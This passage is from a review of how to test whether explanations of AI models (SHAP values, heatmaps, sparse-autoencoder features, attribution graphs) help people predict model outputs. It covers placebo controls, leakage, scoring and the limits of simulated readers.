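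This criticism applies less to auditors than to doctors or loan officers, because predicting the model is part of an auditor's job. Still, an auditor with a hundred cases to review may give each explanation less attention than a participant whose only task is to use it.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) also found a clear preference for one method without a clear difference in performance. Its method divides a picture into shapes and gives each one a SHAP contribution. Forty-three people saw only the part of each picture that a method had marked as most important, and chose from a list what the object was. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older method that produces a heatmap. With about 244 pictures per method, the 2-point gap could easily be chance. But when participants compared the heatmaps side by side, 60.1% of their choices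 favoured MorphoSHAP and 15.2% favoured Grad-CAM.

However, participants had to name the object in the picture, not predict the model's output. If a model mistakes a dog for a wolf, someone who correctly answers "dog" has not predicted the model's output. Participants also chose their favourite heatmap after seeing the whole picture and its correct label, and the instructions told them to favour highlighting that was accurate but not too broad. A neat outline of the object would meet that standard even if the model had relied on something else. The study is good evidence that people can strongly prefer a format that does not help them recognise more objects, but it is only indirect evidence about prediction.

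### When ratings are informative

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the second meal experiment, people who saw explanations rated the AI's helpfulness higher than people who saw only its recommendations did (3.78 compared with 3.26 out of 5), and they judged the meals correctly more often (74% compared with 68%).

In another experiment by Schuff and colleagues, 200 people rated one of five fictional classifiers that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The researchers made some classifiers harder to predict by showing fewer examples or by giving inconsistent answers for the same shape. People's ratings broadly followed these differences, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people had a false sense of understanding the review classifier because they could judge for themselves whether a restaurant review was positive, while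 they had no opinion on whether a blue circle belongs in class A. If so, auditors should be most wary of feeling that they understand a model when they know its subject well.

Explanations can improve people's understanding of a model while lowering their ratings of that understanding. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings did both. In its own study, participants said that the explanations had made them realise how much more there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard. This may also partly explain why ratings fell at the end of the loan study, where participants saw the SHAP values for all eight test cases along with their results.

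Ratings can also help predict whether people will use an explanation. For comparison, Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. That feeling could put students off the better method. Auditors might likewise find a format confusing and avoid it even though it improves their predictions, and researchers who measured only accuracy would not find out.

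A high rating with a low score is more dangerous than the reverse, because an auditor who wrongly thinks she understands a model may see no need to test it. Chromik and colleagues suggest building a sequence like theirs, with self-explanation, a test and feedback, into explanation tools. In their study, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the sequence had helped them judge their own understanding better.

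## How should a test of prediction be built?

People often rate an explanation highly but predict the model poorly, so researchers have to test an explanation by having people predict the model's outputs and counting how often they are right. The score depends heavily on the details of the test. Suppose a team wants to find out whether SHAP explanations help auditors predict the decisions of a bank's loan model.

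### Keep the answer out of the explanation

The simplest test shows an auditor the contributions +3, +2 and −4 for one applicant and asks whether the model approves the loan. But the contributions add up to the output, so she can answer without knowing anything about the model, or even that the features are income, savings and debts. This is leakage. A quick way to check for it is to cover the feature names and values. If people still predict well, they can get the answer from the contributions alone.

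A leaky test also measures something auditors never need to do. Calculating an applicant's SHAP contributions requires running the model on her, so an auditor who has them can look up the decision. LIME has the same problem, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* points out that a LIME explanation even includes a predicted probability. Written explanations can also leak the decision. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested language models' narratives about SHAP values. They never compared a narrative alone with no explanation, because the narrative would have got credit for information that came from the SHAP values.

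One way to prevent leakage is to have people study explained cases, then predict new ones without explanations. Scores can then drop sharply, as they did in the forest task by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, which shows how much leakage can inflate them. But people now have to remember what they learned, so a format may fail only because it is hard to memorise. The team can avoid this by leaving the explained cases on the screen, just as a real auditor would have her notes to consult. This does not leak the answers, because the contributions for one applicant do not add up to the decision on another.

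Another remedy is to explain one case and ask people to predict the model's output for a changed version of it. Small changes often leave the output the same, so people can answer correctly by repeating the original output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* therefore used changes that altered the output half the time.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, show that people's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is changed. Their 28 participants saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. Without an explanation, they were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the question. Many people repeated the original answer. If a test included only the first kind of follow-up, people would do well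 without an explanation, so even a good one would seem to help little.

Some explanations can stay visible during the test because they don't give away the answer. Readers given the weights still have to multiply them by the applicant's values. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people given the heatmaps still had to see whether the highlighted stretch was a peak or a valley.

### Compare with no explanation and with a useless one

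People get better at predicting a model just by seeing its decisions. One group should therefore study the same applicants and decisions for the same length of time, without seeing the contributions. Baer and colleagues had no such group, so they cannot tell whether their least accurate heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help them.

Another group should see a placebo, an explanation that looks real but contains no information about the model. If people do as well with the placebo as with the real explanation, the benefit came from something else, such as looking at each case for longer. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, with 796 people recruited online. Each participant saw bar charts for ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and picked the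 model in each pair that they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was always the right answer.

The charts showed the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso, two methods that keep weights small), SHAP values, or random numbers as a placebo. The models used either 19 features or those 19 plus eight more.

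| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people who saw random numbers as a placebo explanation were right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest this is because the screen also showed how far each model had missed the price of one past listing. Choosing the model with the smaller error gave the right answer for six of the ten pairs, compared with five of ten in the test with 19 features. The instructions had warned people not to rely on this error. People who saw SHAP values were right 69.5% of the time, about 9 points more than with the placebo. Without the placebo, SHAP would seem to add almost 20 points over guessing.

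Even those 9 points may not all come from SHAP, because SHAP and ridge were tested with different pairs of models. For SHAP with 27 features, the New York and Los Angeles models scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the new listings. For ridge with 19 features, the corresponding models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so there was hardly any difference to notice. A new test should explain the same models in every format.

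Dinu and colleagues also estimated how much depended on the people and the items, using a model from educational testing:

log odds of a right answer = person's ability + item's easiness + effects of the format and other factors

Even on a cautious estimate, the easiness of the items had a standard deviation of 0.59, larger than almost every other effect in the model. If people get an average item right half the time, they get an item one standard deviation easier right 64% of the time and an item one standard deviation harder right 36% of the time. A format could therefore seem better only because its group had easier items. The loan team should give every group the same items, use many of them, and include item easiness in the analysis. Dinu and colleagues adjusted for people's confidence, but the loan team should not, because an explanation can change confidence and the adjustment may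 then remove part of the explanation's effect.

The study found no sign that the number of features on the chart mattered, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted worse from eight weights than from two. The results do not conflict, because the study asked people to pick the better of two models, not to predict a model's output. For the same reason, the percentages in the table do not measure how well people can predict from any of these formats.

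For SHAP explanations, the team could make a placebo by shuffling the contributions among the features. The first applicant would then have +3 for debts, +2 for income and −4 for savings. The total would still be +1, so people who only read the total would do as well as before, while people who had been learning how the model uses debts would do worse.

### Decide in advance who and what to include

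Someone who knows about lending can guess many of the bank's decisions without an explanation. Researchers can prevent this by using invented material, such as aliens or unlabelled curves, or by making the model wrong in half of the cases. Invented material isolates the effect of the explanation, but real auditors know about lending, and their knowledge may help or mislead them. The loan team could use meaningless feature names in one part of the test and real names in another. In the part with real names, it should separately score the cases in which the model does something a loan officer would not expect, because an auditor most needs to foresee those. Baer and colleagues could not examine such cases because their simulated AI was always right. They recommend varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

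The team should also decide whose answers to leave out before it sees any scores, and use the same check for everyone. Baer and colleagues turned away people who failed a comprehension check twice, then assigned the rest to groups. They published their exclusion rules in advance and in the end analysed all 200 participants. By contrast, the CoAX study used different checks for different groups, and in one analysis the alien study kept only the better-scoring half of each group.

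Some formats take longer to read than others, so the team must choose whether to give everyone the same number of explained cases or the same amount of time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* fixed the number of cases and let people read at their own pace, but notes that researchers could fix the time instead. An untimed test measures what people can do with an explanation, while a timed one is closer to the work of an auditor with a hundred files. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test without a limit, record how long people take, and repeat some items with a time limit.

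Small groups are a common weakness. Baer and colleagues recruited about 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points if scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. But the standard deviation was 23.7 points among people with fully correct heatmaps, because some learned the pattern and others did not. If both groups in a comparison vary that much, the study needs nearly twice as many people to detect the same difference.

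### Include items that reveal the reader's rule

A reader who adds the contributions often gives the same answer as one who takes a shortcut. If the contributions are +3, +2 and +1, for instance, she will predict a positive total whether she adds them, counts the plus signs or looks only at the +3. A test made only of such cases cannot show which method she used, so it should also include items for which the methods give different answers.

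| Item | Adds | Counts signs | Uses the largest term | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total of +4, −1, −1, −1 positive? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is the total of +3, −2, −2 positive? | no | no | yes | no |
| Which total is higher, "+5" or "+5, +1"? | +5, +1 | +5, +1 | neither | +5 |

The first total is +1 although three of its four terms are negative, and the second is −1 although its largest term is positive. No two columns of the table are the same, so the three answers together show which rule the reader is using, provided the reader uses it consistently.

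These items show the contributions and hide only the total. They deliberately give people enough information to work out the answer, because they test whether people can combine contributions rather than whether they know the model. They need a separate score.

The first two items also have the same clarity ratio from CoXAM, 1/7, because in each the total is 1 and the sizes of the terms add up to 7. If someone gets one right and the other wrong, how nearly the terms cancel is unlikely to be the reason. A good control item is +3.5, +0.5, −3, which has the same ratio but is positive under every rule in the table.

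The test should also include some items with their signs reversed, to distinguish readers who give negative numbers double weight from those who only count signs. With +4, −1, −1, −1, both wrongly conclude that the total is not positive, since the first kind of reader computes 4 − 6 = −2 and the second sees more minuses than pluses. With −4, +1, +1, +1, the first computes −8 + 3 = −5 and correctly concludes that the total is negative, while the second wrongly concludes that it is positive.

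The ranking item may not reveal averaging, because people are more likely to add when they see two options together. Someone who averages single explanations may still rank "+5, +1" above "+5" when the two are side by side. The team can detect this by showing the two explanations far apart in the test and asking for the total of each. A person who adds will answer 5 and 6, and one who averages will answer 5 and 3.

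Changing the order of the terms can reveal readers who adjust an estimate step by step. Someone who starts at the first number and moves halfway towards each new one gets −0.75 for +3, +2, −4, but +1 for the same numbers in reverse. Someone who adds the numbers gets the same total in either order.

A single average would hide most of this information. Suppose the test has eight control items, eight items of each kind in the table, and these four readers:

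| Reader | Control | Counting misleads | Largest term misleads | Ranking | All 32 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts signs | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 75% |
| Averages | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 75% |
| Adds, but slips on a quarter of items | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| Uses the largest term, guesses if tied | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 63% |

Three of them score 75%, but they need different help. The first needs to pay attention to the size of each term, the second may only need to hear that the numbers should be added, and the third needs a calculator. Eight items of each kind are enough to draw some conclusions about one person, because someone guessing on eight yes-or-no items gets seven or eight right only 3.5% of the time.

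None of these items tests whether a reader knows when adding does not work. The team needs a model with an interaction to test that. In the house price example, SHAP splits the price of a big house in a good location into 250,000 + 87,500 + 62,500 = 400,000. The team could show this split and the prices of the other three types of house during practice, then ask for the price of a big house in a bad location. A reader who just subtracts the 62,500 for location will answer 337,500, but the model's price is 250,000.

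### Score against a baseline and a ceiling

An accuracy of 70% is good if guessing gives 20%, and poor if it gives 65%. To compare tests, researchers can calculate how much of the possible improvement people achieved:

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (best possible accuracy − baseline)

Scores should be corrected for both guessing and the best possible accuracy, which is not always 100%. In the mushroom task by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, guessing would give 50%, and following the explanation perfectly would give 90%. People who saw the weights were right 65.6% of the time, which is 15.6 of the 40 points between guessing and the best possible accuracy, or 39%. People who saw the decision tree were right 78.7% of the time, or 72% after the same correction.

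If the bank approves 80% of applicants, anyone who always answers "approved" will be right 80% of the time, so the baseline isn't 50% just because there are two possible answers. The team can test people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or use the accuracy of a group without explanations as the baseline. Using the comparison group is usually better because it also accounts for what people know about loans and learn from practice.

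Luck matters more for individuals. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has a 25% chance of getting at least 12 right, but only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16.

An auditor also needs to know when she might be wrong, so the test should ask how confident she is in each answer. In the study of follow-up questions by Hong and Roth, explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Such a scale makes it hard to tell whether people were overconfident, because nobody has defined how often a person with a confidence of 4 should be right. Percentages solve this problem, because a well-calibrated person is right on about 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence.

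The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose an auditor gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right:

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

She would have scored 0.25 by guessing and reporting 50% confidence every time. If she had kept her ten answers but reported 60% confidence in each, she would have scored 0.24. An explanation that raises confidence without raising accuracy can therefore worsen her score.

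### Can an automatic quality score replace the test?

To avoid the cost of testing people, most researchers in computer science score explanations automatically. A common score measures correctness, or how well the explanation reflects what the model uses. For example, a program can remove the features the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes. Researchers assume that a more correct explanation will be more useful to people.

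Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by controlling how much of the decisive part of the curve each heatmap covered. The task used no real AI model, so the researchers knew the right explanation exactly. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
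| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy rose unevenly as the heatmaps became more correct. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out a gain of 10 points or more. Going from 70% to 85% raised accuracy by about 8 points. The effect of going from 85% to 100% is unclear, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 15. With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well, while many others were close to guessing. When heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody's accuracy was above 75%.

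A method could improve its automatic score from 55% to 70% without helping anyone predict the model, and even a perfect score would not guarantee that most people can. A low score is still a good reason to reject an explanation. These conclusions come from one simple task, where the score measured overlap with a known region. That score may not match the ones researchers use for real models, where nobody knows the right explanation.

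For additive explanations, the threshold probably also varies from case to case, because small errors can change the sign of a total only when the contributions nearly cancel. An average correctness score over many applicants would not show which decisions are this sensitive to small errors.

### Can simulated readers replace people?

Running the test on simulated readers instead of people also saves money. CoAX and CoXAM imitate human shortcuts, and their makers fitted them to people's answers. Researchers train most other simulated readers only to give correct answers.

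In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained neural networks on the same information that participants in a user study would see (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*). If a network cannot learn to answer from an explanation, the explanation may not contain the answer. In one task, the network saw a case and its explanation and predicted whether the output would rise if one feature increased. In another, it looked for the planted error from the study by Kaur and colleagues, in which many high earners had the same age. The researchers also gave both tasks to people, 20 for each explanation.

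| Task | Explanation | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a change | LIME | 99% | 69% |
| Effect of a change | SHAP | 57% | 41% |
| Effect of a change | Generalised additive model | 57% | 46% |
| Effect of a change | None | 58% | 49% |
| Planted error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Planted error | Generalised additive model | 100% | 64% |
| Planted error | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Planted error | None | 67% | 41% |

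The networks' results correctly showed which formats helped people in each task. They also correctly showed that SHAP does not help people predict the effect of a change, as the mathematics in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* would suggest. But the networks' accuracy did not predict people's accuracy well, and the two differed by 9 to 36 points. Chen and colleagues say their method should help researchers choose what to test on people, but should not replace those tests.

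Their third comparison set networks against the participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* on forward simulation. LIME came first for both groups, with the networks right at least 94% of the time and the people 82%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two groups took different tests. The networks saw the explanation of each test case, which for LIME nearly gives away the answer, while the people never saw explanations for the cases in their forward test. The 82% also includes the people's answers in the counterfactual test.

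Researchers still use trained stand-ins in this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first, and uses its accuracy to estimate how useful an explanation is to people. The second model has the same architecture as the first, so it is a rather unusual substitute for a human reader. The paper justifies the method with a reported correlation between such scores and human evaluations, but the approach comes from earlier work in which the results for people and trained models differed considerably.

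Two papers from 2026 used language models as readers, with no human participants. In one, Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by quotations from the text. GPT-5-mini then predicted another model's answers to new questions about the same text. Quoting the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 points, while quoting the most important word made almost no difference. The other model's own step-by-step reasoning helped most, raising the share by 18 to 24 points.

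However, much of that last gain had little to do with the particular model. Seeing one model's reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24 points on that model's answers and by 18 points on other models' answers. The predictor must have learned mostly about the text, which a test without this control would not have shown. Hong and Roth also trained small models on the explanations as a second kind of simulated reader. For attributions, the two methods agreed weakly or ranked the results in opposite orders, so at least one must be a poor guide to how people would rank these explanations. The researchers leave open how closely such predictions match human ones.

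Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both to write narratives about SHAP values and to make all 2,730 judgements about them. The underlying model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. In the task that the paper calls forward simulation, the language models saw the forecast and had to guess how large its error was, so the task did not test whether they could predict the output. They were right 45.0% of the time without a narrative, 47.9% with the narrative for that week and 45.8% with a placebo narrative about a different week. These differences are well within what chance could produce.

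In one experiment, narratives made language models worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. When the researchers distorted the inputs, the models recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The paper also concludes that text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence is mixed, since the placebo's effect was borderline (p = 0.051) and real narratives raised confidence significantly in one experiment but not in another. In any case, an increase in a language model's reported confidence is only weak evidence that a person would feel more confident.

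Few studies have directly compared language models' predictions with people's. In the study with 28 participants, Hong and Roth also gave the follow-up questions to language models. The models' yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match 50%. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. These figures are not quite comparable, because people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the language models' figures are averages over explanations from three models. Even so, a researcher relying on the language models would have greatly overestimated how much explanations helped people.

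*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reports a better match. It used seven language models to repeat a user study of two types of explanation and reached most of the original conclusions, although the match varied between models and settings. According to Lukassen and colleagues, this work also found language models less reliable at checking numbers, which is a serious weakness for studying additive explanations.

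Newer models will predict better because they add more reliably, but this does not make them better stand-ins for people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier simulations that reproduced classic psychological effects with a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning the models were more accurate than people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models simulating readers can also ignore explanations, for example if they already know the answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot stand in for people in situations too far from their training data, and a new explanation format could be such a situation.

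*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes checking whether simulated participants reproduce particular human effects. This is more demanding than the usual checks described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which are whether raters can tell simulated answers from human ones and whether the answers agree with theory. The usual checks are not enough here. In a test of additive explanations, agreeing with theory would mean adding perfectly, which many people fail to do. A suitable effect to check is that people predict an apartment model's output less accurately when they see its eight weights than when they see none. A simulated reader that does better with the weights cannot be trusted to predict which formats will confuse people.

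Simulated readers are much better suited to finding faults in the test itself. The loan team could remove the feature names and values from its explanations and ask a language model to predict each decision from what is left. If the model succeeds, the explanations leak the decisions, and the team can fix them before paying any participants.

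## Do these findings carry over to explanations built from a language model's internal features?

Most readers in the experiments on weights had to combine two to eight terms, usually with plain meanings such as bathrooms or debts. A sparse autoencoder's explanation of a language model has dozens of terms for every token (a word or part of a word), and each term's label is another model's guess. Researchers have tested the labels and measured how the features' effects combine. But there is no known study in which people predicted a language model's output from a list of such features, so the evidence on whether the findings carry over is indirect.

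### Why features should make sense on their own

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that features are interpretable only if they have a property called independent additivity. If zᵢ is the activity of one feature and e(zᵢ) is its explanation, then:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

If each feature's meaning were independent of the others, someone who understands each feature separately would also understand them together. The argument for requiring this independence is that people have limited working memory. Without it, a reader would have to learn what each combination of features means, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs and far more combinations of three or more.

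This is a good reason to want additivity, but it doesn't show that real features are additive, or that readers need them to be fully additive. Only features that are active together can interact in a given case, and a reader could cope with a few important exceptions, just as people coped with separate sums for small and large houses. The argument rules out features that all depend on one another, but not features that are mostly independent.

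### Vectors add, but meanings may not

The plus sign on the right of the formula means different things for different kinds of explanation. For vectors, it means ordinary addition. A standard sparse autoencoder's output is a sum of vectors, so it has the property automatically. For explanations in English, Ayonrinde and colleagues say the plus sign typically means joining the words, as in "big" + "blue" + "bouncy" + "ball".

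That example works because a big blue bouncy ball is blue, bouncy and a ball. But a fake gun is not a gun, and a small elephant is larger than a big dog. "Fake" cancels part of what "gun" means, and "small" here means small for an elephant. The vectors would add just as exactly in these cases, but a reader who joined the labels could misunderstand what the model represents.

A language model might avoid this problem by having a single feature for fake guns, so only experiments can show how much the problem matters. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested phrases that should be easy, with up to five compatible adjectives before a noun, as in "This is a yellow shovel." A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should have stayed active. Instead, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and the share grew with each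 adjective.

The count treats a barely active feature like a strong one, so it may overstate the change in meaning. For any one sentence, the new features still add up to roughly the new activations. But an auditor who knows the features for "shovel" and "yellow" can't reliably predict the features for "yellow shovel".

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, argue more generally that studying a feature alone does not reveal its role in the whole. They propose features that respond to combinations of directions, which makes interactions explicit. *PolySAE* also makes interactions explicit, with terms for pairs and triples of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues' condition excludes such nonlinear sums. A plain sum is easier to read, but readers have to guess at the interactions that these extra terms would show.

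### Sixty-five labels for one token

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At one layer, about 65 of its 25,000 features are active on each token. A 100-token prompt would therefore produce about 6,500 entries for that layer alone. The longest list in the study of photographed scenes had 32 concepts, and a computer did the adding.

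Labels are also harder to combine than numbers. A reader can add numbers into a running total, but she has to remember labels such as "Byzantine Empire" and "meningitis symptoms" separately. A long list of labels can therefore overload her memory even if the features never interact.

To compare the lengths of explanations, Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length, the number of bits needed to transmit one. They give an upper limit:

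bits = active features × (bits per strength + log₂ of dictionary size)

For GPT-2, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but its formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. With either figure, the 65 features have the shortest description, though they capture only 93% of the variation in the activations.

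An explanation's length in bits measures how much data it takes to send, not how much effort it takes to read. A computer needs to receive the dictionary only once, but a person would have to learn 25,000 labels or keep looking them up. A short explanation may also predict badly. The later framework in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats conciseness as one virtue among several and requires a valid explanation to yield testable predictions.

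Description length helps explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose "blue" and "ball" each apply to 10% of texts, independently. An autoencoder can learn these two features or three narrower ones: blue things that are not balls, balls that are not blue, and blue balls. With three, slightly fewer features are active on average (0.19 instead of 0.20), because a blue ball activates one feature instead of two. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours splitting. But the three features take slightly more bits to describe (0.954 instead of 0.938), so minimising description length would favour the original two. If blue things were usually balls, minimising description length would favour splitting too.

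Splitting a feature into narrower ones can mislead an auditor who searches for "ball" and finds nothing because the active feature is "blue ball". It can also help her, since a separate feature for fake guns would give the combination of "fake" and "gun" its own label. Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish useful splits from wasteful ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

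They propose arranging related features in trees to shorten the description. A conventional autoencoder might learn "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. In a tree, "animal" is active for both, and "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. A reader could then stop at "animal" when the detail doesn't matter. If the 65 features formed trees of five, she could start with 13 labels.

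The saving in bits can be tiny. If 10% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the tree takes 0.569 bits and the separate features take 0.573. The benefit would then have to come from trees being easier to read, which nobody measured. The paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits, had no human readers and did not test trees. Trees also handle only the relation between a parent and its children, and "fake" and "gun" would probably belong to different trees.

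### When effects on the output add

The features' effects on the output might add up even if their labels do not combine neatly. In their removal experiments, Ma and colleagues predicted the effect of each combination by adding one number for each feature involved, using a prompt's 16 most active features. For new combinations, the predicted ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. Adding a number for each pair of features raised it to 0.996. The effects of the learned features also came closer to adding up than those of randomly rotated directions in all 18 comparisons.

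The results were much worse when the researchers steered the model on difficult exam questions by adding 16 directions to its activations. The simple sum had a rank correlation of only 0.587, and including pairs raised it to 0.779. Effects may therefore nearly add up when an auditor removes features that are already active, but not when she pushes the model in several new directions. The steering result comes from one model and one set of directions.

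An auditor could not work out even the near-perfect sum from the labels. To fit the numbers for each prompt, the researchers measured the model's response to 256 combinations, and the numbers apply only to that prompt. She can learn from the label "Byzantine Empire" when a feature is active, but not how much it changes the answer. She would also have many pairs of features to keep track of, since 16 features form 120 pairs and 65 form 2,080.

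### Testing labels one at a time

Researchers usually test a label by whether it predicts when a single feature will be active. *SAGE* (2025) uses two automatic scores. For the first, a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activity on new text. For the second, the model writes sentences from the label, and the score is the share that activate the feature strongly. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) takes much the same approach. GPT-5.6-Terra reads the explanation of one visual feature and picks which of two images activates it more.

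In a similar test in *SAEExplainer* (2026), three human annotators read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With the best method's labels, they were right for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever a label didn't help, about a quarter of the labels were uninformative. At that rate, a list of 65 labels would contain about 16 uninformative ones.

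People need a long time to study even two features without labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people studied two features of an image model, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. For each feature, they looked at example images, described the concept and predicted how active the feature would be in different parts of other images. Both features together took 25 minutes on average, which is why the researchers used only two. At that pace, 65 features would take more than 13 hours.

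A label can pass all these tests and still be useless for predicting the output. Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish features as results of the input from features as causes of the output, and these tests cover only features as results. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) comes closer to covering features as causes, with a tool that plots a feature's activity against a classifier's predicted probabilities. But the tool plots one feature at a time, and any relationship it shows may be due to other features that tend to be active in the same texts.

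### Sums that run through the whole model

Attribution graphs connect features across layers. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes, researchers first build a replacement model in which sparse features do part of the original's work. For one prompt, the graph then links the tokens to features, features to later features, and features to possible next tokens. Each link has a contribution:

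contribution = activity of the source × its linear influence on the target

This is value times weight, as in the loan model, except that the influence applies to only one prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the replacement model freezes attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on. Changing the prompt may change the attention, so an auditor can't assume the same contributions will apply. LIME has a similar limitation.

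To make the graphs readable, researchers group features that play similar roles. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), experts did this by hand and added up the contributions between groups. Adding can hide a conflict, because contributions of +3 and −3 between two groups would appear as no connection. Another prompt might change only one of these contributions.

The same researchers suppressed a group of features for Mars and activated a group for Earth, and the model's output changed to match. This shows that experts can sometimes predict what a combination will do. But it was a selected example, and all the features they activated supported the same answer. An auditor would find it harder to predict the output when strong features support different answers.

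Contributions can also add up correctly within a graph and still misrepresent the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) checked for this in an image generator by switching features off in the original model and comparing the effects with predictions from the graph. The predictions were calculated from the graph, so the test does not show whether a person could make them by reading it.

### Predicting from several features at once

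The closest tests of whether readers can predict a model's output from a combination of features use language models as the readers. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a list of concepts from inside a text classifier, along with each concept's importance for each class. Some of the concepts were found by sparse autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts without seeing explanations for those texts. The researchers used its prediction scores to rank methods of finding concepts.

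A later replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, casts doubt on what such scores mean. The researchers balanced the test so that always giving the true answer would score 50%. Given only the task description and class names, and nothing about the classifier, the language model still scored over 70% on several datasets, so it must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. In one comparison, it had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method's concept for "dentist" included "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's consisted of academic words that counted against "dentist". The language model scored 71% with each method.

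In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) showed a language model between one and five sparse-autoencoder features from a classifier and asked it to judge whether the classifier had been trained on toxic comments. Three features held nearly all the useful information, but they raised the language model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. The language model therefore left much of the information unused, even with a very short list. The test subject was again a language model rather than a person, and the task was to detect a fault in training, not to predict an output.

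Researchers could use Ma and colleagues' method to test people directly. Participants could see 16 labels with their measured effects and choose which of two combinations would produce the stronger response. The researchers would already know the right answers, and they could vary the number of features or hide the measured effects. If people did well with the effects but badly with the labels alone, the main obstacle would be knowing what each feature does, rather than adding their effects.

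### What auditing exercises test

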